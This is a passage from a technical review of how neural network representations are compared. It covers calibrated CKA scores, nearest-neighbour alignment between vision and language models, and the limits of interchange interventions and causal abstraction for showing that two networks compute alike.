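This score can't show whether two representations are losslessly equivalent. Multiplying one unit's activations by 100 loses no information but can change every input's nearest neighbours. Two representations can also have the same nearest neighbours for every input but different distances between inputs. The hypothesis is about shared geometry, which is in some ways a stronger condition than equal information and in other ways a weaker one.

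### Correcting for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests how much of the reported convergence comes from model size. Wide layers inflate CKA when there are few inputs. Some models in this comparison had eight times as many units as inputs, which is enough to give two unrelated layers a CKA of about 0.89.

Depth also inflates scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still have an advantage.

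The paper's remedy, null calibration, measures the inflation directly:

1. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, using the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Compare all the layers again and record the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times, and let τ be the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed.
4. If the real score s is above τ, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise report zero.

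For example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4, and a perfect score of 1 remains 1.

The paper applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated scores showed no systematic increase with size. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85 because that score's chance level doesn't depend on width.

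The models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on distances. A version of CKA that responds only to very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on each input's neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

### Larger evaluation sets

Koepke and colleagues question how local these neighbourhoods are. In a collection of only 1,024, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

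They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and enlarged the collection of possible neighbours. With 15 million candidates, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbour. Both scores are still far above chance, but the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

Some decline is inevitable, because small differences between representations matter more in a crowded collection. But Koepke and colleagues found that scores collapsed only when they compared a vision model with a language model. When they compared two language models or two vision models on collections of one million and 15 million items, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

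When they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between vision and language stayed stable at every collection size. This reconciles their findings with null calibration, because the agreement that remains after calibration is about broad groups of similar things, which the models share.

The trend for stronger language models to agree better with DINOv2 also disappeared when the comparison used a million candidates and ten neighbours. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models in the original set-up and found that recent ones did not continue the upward trend when ability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by text prediction or everyday common sense.

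The researchers also tested whether short captions limited the agreement between vision and language models. They generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and compared the models with RSA. Longer captions raised the agreement, but the gains stopped at 100–250 words, when agreement was only 51–58% of the level between two vision models. Measured with CKA, the figure was 83–92%, which is higher because CKA mostly reflects the few directions with the most variance. With only the top three components of each representation, RSA was 0.75. Adding the remaining components lowered it to 0.55, although each model ordered those finer details consistently.

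Images and captions also contain different information. If two different photographs have the same caption, a language model can't distinguish them from the caption alone, so translation can't be lossless in both directions, however large the models are. Koepke and colleagues propose testing this directly by having one model describe an image and another try to rebuild it from the description alone.

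### Training for agreement

The newest work suggests that the training method may matter more than size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies networks that learn to give related inputs similar representations, as LeJEPA does. It proves that under idealised conditions, such networks trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation up to a rotation. One condition, which real captions don't meet, is that every image or caption completely determines the underlying scene.

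Their explanation depends on which inputs the training treats as related. Two captions that different people wrote for the same photograph share the scene but not the wording, whereas two halves of one caption share both. A network trained on the halves may therefore devote some dimensions to wording, which has no counterpart in an image model. On the paper's scale, two unrelated representations with k dimensions have a squared error of 2k after the best rotation, and each dimension devoted to wording adds at least 2 to the error. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction has the same weakness, because a passage and its continuation come from the same document.

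On the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, a text network with 109 million parameters, trained on different captions of the same images, scored 0.184 against DINOv2. The best ordinary language model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154 with about 660 times as many parameters. On the same collection of captions, training on related captions needed 1/42 as many samples as next-token prediction to reach the same score.

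A score of 0.184 still means the models share fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. The score comes from the same small benchmark on which Koepke and colleagues found mostly coarse agreement.

In one application, Balestriero and LeCun connected image networks to a language model by fitting a single linear map with orthonormal rows, meaning that each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Only this map was trained on images paired with captions. The combined system captioned photographs with a score of 0.838 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with captions written by people. The map goes only from images to text, and a good caption needs only a small part of what the image network represents.

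## Whether the same information means the same computation

A map fitted between two layers relates their activations, but it doesn't show how either network computed those activations or uses them afterward. As the XOR codes showed, two layers may hold the same information in dissimilar forms. Even if they hold it in a similar form, the two networks may compute by different steps.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with two small circuits. Both solve the hierarchical equality task, in which the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Each circuit has two intermediate variables:

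- *Circuit 1.* B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for the second pair. The output is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.
- *Circuit 2.* D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ is 1 if the correct answer is "yes", which the circuit works out from all four objects in one step. The output copies D₂.

The two middle layers are losslessly equivalent, because D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ = B₂, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. But reversing B₁ always reverses Circuit 1's answer, while reversing D₁ never affects Circuit 2's.

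Even networks with identical activations can compute their outputs differently. Suppose two networks both have a layer with activations (B₁, B₂, E), where E is 1 if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise. One network's output copies E. The other network ignores E and computes 1 − B₁ − B₂ + 2·ReLU(B₁ + B₂ − 1), which gives the same answer. The two layers match perfectly under CKA, RSA and the Procrustes distance, but changing E alone changes only the first network's output.

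### What survives if every layer may be re-encoded

Let f be the function that maps a network's activations at one layer to its activations at the next. If we re-encode the first layer with an invertible map φ and the second with ψ, the function between them becomes ψ∘f∘φ⁻¹, and the network's output stays the same. A coordinate-free description of the network would use only properties that stay the same under every such re-encoding.

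Very few properties of a computation survive smooth re-encoding of its inputs and outputs. Near any point, a smooth function behaves like its matrix J of partial derivatives, and re-encoding turns J into BJA⁻¹, where A and B are invertible matrices. Suitable choices of A and B can turn J into any matrix of the same shape and rank, so only the rank survives. For example, if a layer computes 512 numbers from 512 others through a 22-number summary, the rank is at most 22 everywhere, and no smooth re-encoding can change that.

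Functions between finite sets have a little more structure. Here are two functions from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to itself:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Both f and g factor through a set of two values, since each can be computed by first reducing the input to "a" or "b" and then turning that letter into a number. But no relabelling of the inputs and outputs turns f into g. Relabelling can change which inputs share an output but not how many do, and f splits the five inputs into groups of three and two, while g splits them into groups of four and one. If all five inputs are equally likely, f's output carries 0.97 bits of information and g's carries 0.72.

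If two functions have groups of the same sizes, we can turn one into the other by relabelling the inputs to match the groups and then relabelling the outputs. Free relabelling therefore preserves only the group sizes. There are 3,125 functions from this five-element set to itself, but only seven ways to write 5 as a sum of group sizes, so free relabelling leaves seven distinct functions.

A language model's input is text, which we can't relabel at will, so re-encoding a layer preserves which inputs it distinguishes. But an injective transformer distinguishes all prompts at every layer, so we can re-encode every layer as the prompt itself. The functions between layers then only copy the prompt, and the final step computes the entire output. Unlimited re-encoding therefore removes all evidence of how the network divided up its computation.

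Recovering that evidence requires limiting which re-encodings are allowed. ReLU layers provide one limit because they act on each unit separately. Another option is to exclude re-encodings that change drastically when the weights change slightly.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers also try to identify a network's steps by intervening on it. Under a standard called causal abstraction, a network carries out a given algorithm only if changing an intermediate variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

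Suppose a network for the equality task represents each object by a number and has two units that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the first pair matches, so together they could play the role of B₁. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a source and a base:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the two units.
2. Run it on the base, but replace the activations of these units with the recorded ones.
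3. Compare the output with the algorithm's output for the base when B₁ has its value from the source.

If both pairs match in the base input, the normal answer is "yes". If the first pair doesn't match in the source input, the intervention should change the answer to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own units. Researchers therefore apply an invertible alignment map φ to the layer's activations, swap some coordinates of the result, and apply φ⁻¹ before the network continues. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the tests succeed, usually restricting φ to rotations. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation revealed Circuit 1 in a trained network where no grouping of individual units had.

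### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ may be any invertible map, it can match any algorithm to any network, under five assumptions:

1. The set of inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
2. Every layer's representation is injective.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
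4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
5. The network solves the task.

A version of the equality task with 16 inputs, where each of the four objects takes one of two forms, illustrates the proof. The algorithm first computes B₁, then combines it with the second pair.

1. Number the inputs from 1 to 16, and let φ send the activations for input i to the code (i, i). The first coordinate will stand for B₁, which it determines.
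2. Swapping in the first coordinate from source i while running base j gives the code (i, j). If i and j differ, no input has this code, so we can choose which activation vector φ⁻¹ assigns to it.
3. Choose a vector that makes the network output what the algorithm would output with B₁ from input i and the second pair from input j. Use a different vector for each of the 240 mixed codes, so that φ stays invertible.

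Every interchange test now succeeds, because φ⁻¹ is a lookup table containing the right answer to each one. The same construction would work for any other algorithm that solves the task, so the success is not evidence of how this network solves it.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find such maps. For φ they used either rotations or reversible neural networks, which are flexible but always invertible. Their first network had three layers of 16 units and solved the equality task with over 99% accuracy. With rotations, the scores for Circuit 1 fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished using B₁ and B₂ by then. With reversible networks, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. Even when the equality network had random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

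The second task was indirect object identification. Given text like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair. Sutter and colleagues used the Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but a flexible map achieved perfect scores on randomly initialised models of every size.

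A model that can't do the task violates the fifth assumption. That assumption matters only when an intervention changes nothing, because the map φ then doesn't affect the output. In the other tests, φ can supply answers that the model can't.

By the theorem, a perfect map exists, but training may not find it. For an algorithm that copies the first object and does the rest later, every kind of map scored about 50%. A reversible network trained on only 1,000 examples of this algorithm scored over 99% on those examples, so the maps probably lacked the capacity to memorise the full training set.

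### Simpler maps and unfamiliar inputs

One response is to limit the complexity of the map φ. In the largest Pythia model, reversible networks with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training, but those with one or two layers did so only later. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. The complexity of the map a network needs may therefore provide information beyond the best achievable score.

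But it is unclear how complex a map can be before its success stops counting as evidence. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A strict limit on complexity may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, but under a loose one every algorithm fits. They find it intuitive that their results favour linear encoding, but write that they can't justify this formally. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off and never settled it, though control tasks partly help in both cases.

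Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, because each alignment lets a researcher precisely control the network's output. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by using Circuit 1, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. We couldn't predict this if the child used a lookup table.

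An additional experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this requirement. Their main tests used new sentences, but the names had also appeared in training. When they tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a flexible map still scored perfectly and a rotation scored fairly high.

However, new inputs don't always expose a spurious alignment. In the equality experiment, the random network still scored over 80% on new random objects, probably because a flexible map can learn to compare the objects itself. A map that carries out the algorithm will generalise as well as the algorithm does, even if the network only supplies a copy of the input.

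### Linear maps can also mislead

Another response is to assume that networks encode variables linearly and to allow only linear maps. This rules out the lookup table, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that invertible linear maps can also pass interchange tests for the wrong reason, by connecting a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

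Suppose a network that adds two-digit numbers has a layer with two relevant directions. The activation k along the first is 1 if the ones digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but later layers ignore it. The activation s along the second is 0 for every ordinary input, but later layers would add 10 to the answer if s were above 1 and subtract 10 if it were below −1.

Let φ(k, s) = (k, s − k), which is linear and invertible. If we replace the base's first coordinate with the source's and then apply φ⁻¹, the new value of s is

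k(source) − k(base).

If only the source has a carry, s becomes 2 and the answer rises by 10, as if the base had a carry too. If only the base has a carry, s becomes −2 and the answer falls by 10. If both have a carry or neither does, nothing changes. Every test succeeds, even though the network never uses k. Swapping along a direction at 45 degrees to both would move s by only 1, which isn't enough here. However, the paper proves that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

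Something similar happened when Llama-3.1-8B solved such sums. Rotations couldn't align the model with an algorithm that uses a carry, but a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two coordinates could. In that two-dimensional space, prompts with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while moving along the other changed the answer by 10. Removing both dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The carry direction could even be linked to changes other than 10.

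The removal test is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing components. The model might also represent the carry nonlinearly elsewhere. But high interchange accuracy alone can't show that a model uses a variable, even when the map is linear. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that identifiability theorems can guarantee that a method recovers a unique feature, but not that the model computes with it.

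### Comparing algorithms without stating them

All these tests start from a proposed algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an algorithm without first specifying the algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if the same set of networks implements both.

Their method, Congruity, generates variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task. It measures the distance between two variants by how poorly linear maps predict each one's activations from the other's. In each of n rounds, it checks for both networks whether a variant is at least as close to another variant of the same network as to the other network. If c of these 2n checks succeed, the score is

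1 − |c/n − 1|.

If half the checks succeed, the networks are indistinguishable by this measure and the score is 1. If 90% succeed, c/n is 1.8 and the score is 0.2.

Sun and Toneva relate this measure to the distance D between two algorithms, which is the largest gap between any implementation of one and the nearest implementation of the other. Let R be the distance between the two networks' representations. Then, under their assumptions,

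(R − s)/(1 + L) ≤ D ≤ R + s + κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω.

Here, s combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the error in translating linearly between each network's layers and its output. L limits how much a change in a circuit can alter the representation, and ω is the error in recovering circuit activations from representations. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each algorithm vary.

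For example, if R = 0.5, s = 0.1 and L = 1, the algorithms are at least 0.2 apart. But if the representations match perfectly (R = 0), the upper bound on the distance between the algorithms is still at least κ₁ + κ₂. A perfect match therefore can't establish that two networks share an algorithm if either algorithm has implementations that differ greatly from each other.

The condition that makes s small is also strict, because every layer must be nearly a linear function of the output, and the output nearly a linear function of every layer. Two networks with similar outputs would then have almost linearly related layers even if their algorithms differed, which leaves little for R to detect.

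The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They built each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

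Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit across GPT-2 models and a different one across Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the circuit studies, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could affect linear similarity even if the algorithm were the same. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores that they couldn't explain.

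A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on syntax. Congruity for articles and prepositions was no different from the overall figure.

Sun and Toneva hope that researchers can reuse interpretations this way instead of starting again with every model. The method requires knowing which components matter for the task, but not a description of the algorithm. For the language models, that knowledge came from finding circuits first.

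### Equal similarity scores, different organisation

Sun and Toneva's measure relies on linear similarity, which can miss differences in how a network's units are organised. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed that organisation deliberately. They trained two versions of a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits, using 20 random seeds for each. One version had an extra training goal that pulled units with the same preferred digit towards the same pattern of responses. Both versions classified about 98.5% of images correctly.

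The table compares each version with the ordinary networks. The last two rows describe the networks themselves.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the units that different digits rely on | 0.463 | 0.407 |
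| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences were statistically significant in the last three rows but not in the first three. The measure in the fourth row treats each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the images. Its value is how well the distances between units in one network can match those in another.

RSA, CKA and the Procrustes distance ignore rotations, so they can't distinguish the layer (a, b), where each unit responds to one feature, from (a+b, a−b), where each unit responds to both. Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex was enough for near-maximal scores on most measures. A high score therefore barely constrains what the other neurons do.

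The experiment doesn't fully separate form from computation. With scores of 0.94 to 0.98, the representations could still differ slightly, and those differences could contribute to the gap on blurred images, which is only 3.6 percentage points. Bertram and colleagues don't claim that their measure identifies causal circuits. But their results show that two groups of networks can be indistinguishable by the standard indices and still differ in which units they rely on and how they handle unfamiliar images.

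### What a map lets a researcher carry over

Suppose exact maps φ and ψ take network A's activations to network B's at two consecutive layers, and let f_A and f_B be the functions from the first of these layers to the second. For the activations h that A produces on any ordinary input,

ψ(f_A(h)) = f_B(φ(h)),

because both sides equal B's activations at the second layer. The equation holds on these inputs however each network computes, so confirming it there provides no evidence of shared steps. A causal finding carries over only if the equation also holds for the activations that an intervention creates. Finding out takes interventions on both networks.

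Even then, the map may not preserve a finding's location. In the two circuits, setting B₁ to 0 corresponds to setting D₁ to 0 and also making D₂ equal to 1 only when the second pair doesn't match. Circuit 2 therefore has an operation with the same effect, but it sets two variables instead of one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states more generally that an invertible map can carry an abstraction over to a re-encoded model, but that exact agreement under interventions doesn't reveal which part of the model represents each variable.

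What a researcher needs therefore depends on the finding:

| Finding in network A | What it takes to establish it in network B |
|---|---|
| A layer determines some property of the input | An exact map of any kind from B's layer to A's |
| A linear probe can read the property | An affine map from B's layer to A's that is accurate in the probe's direction |
| Adding a vector to the activations changes the output | A map from A's layer to B's, and a test of the transferred vector in B |
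| The network uses the property to produce its output | Interventions in B, including a check that removing the property changes B's normal behaviour |
| Particular units compute the property | A match between individual units in the two networks, and interventions on B's units |

The first two rows need no intervention because they concern only what a reader could extract from the activations. For the other rows, a map provides a hypothesis about B, and testing it is quicker than finding one from scratch. If a researcher knows which direction in a small model controls the name it outputs, the map gives them one direction to test in a larger model with thousands of dimensions.
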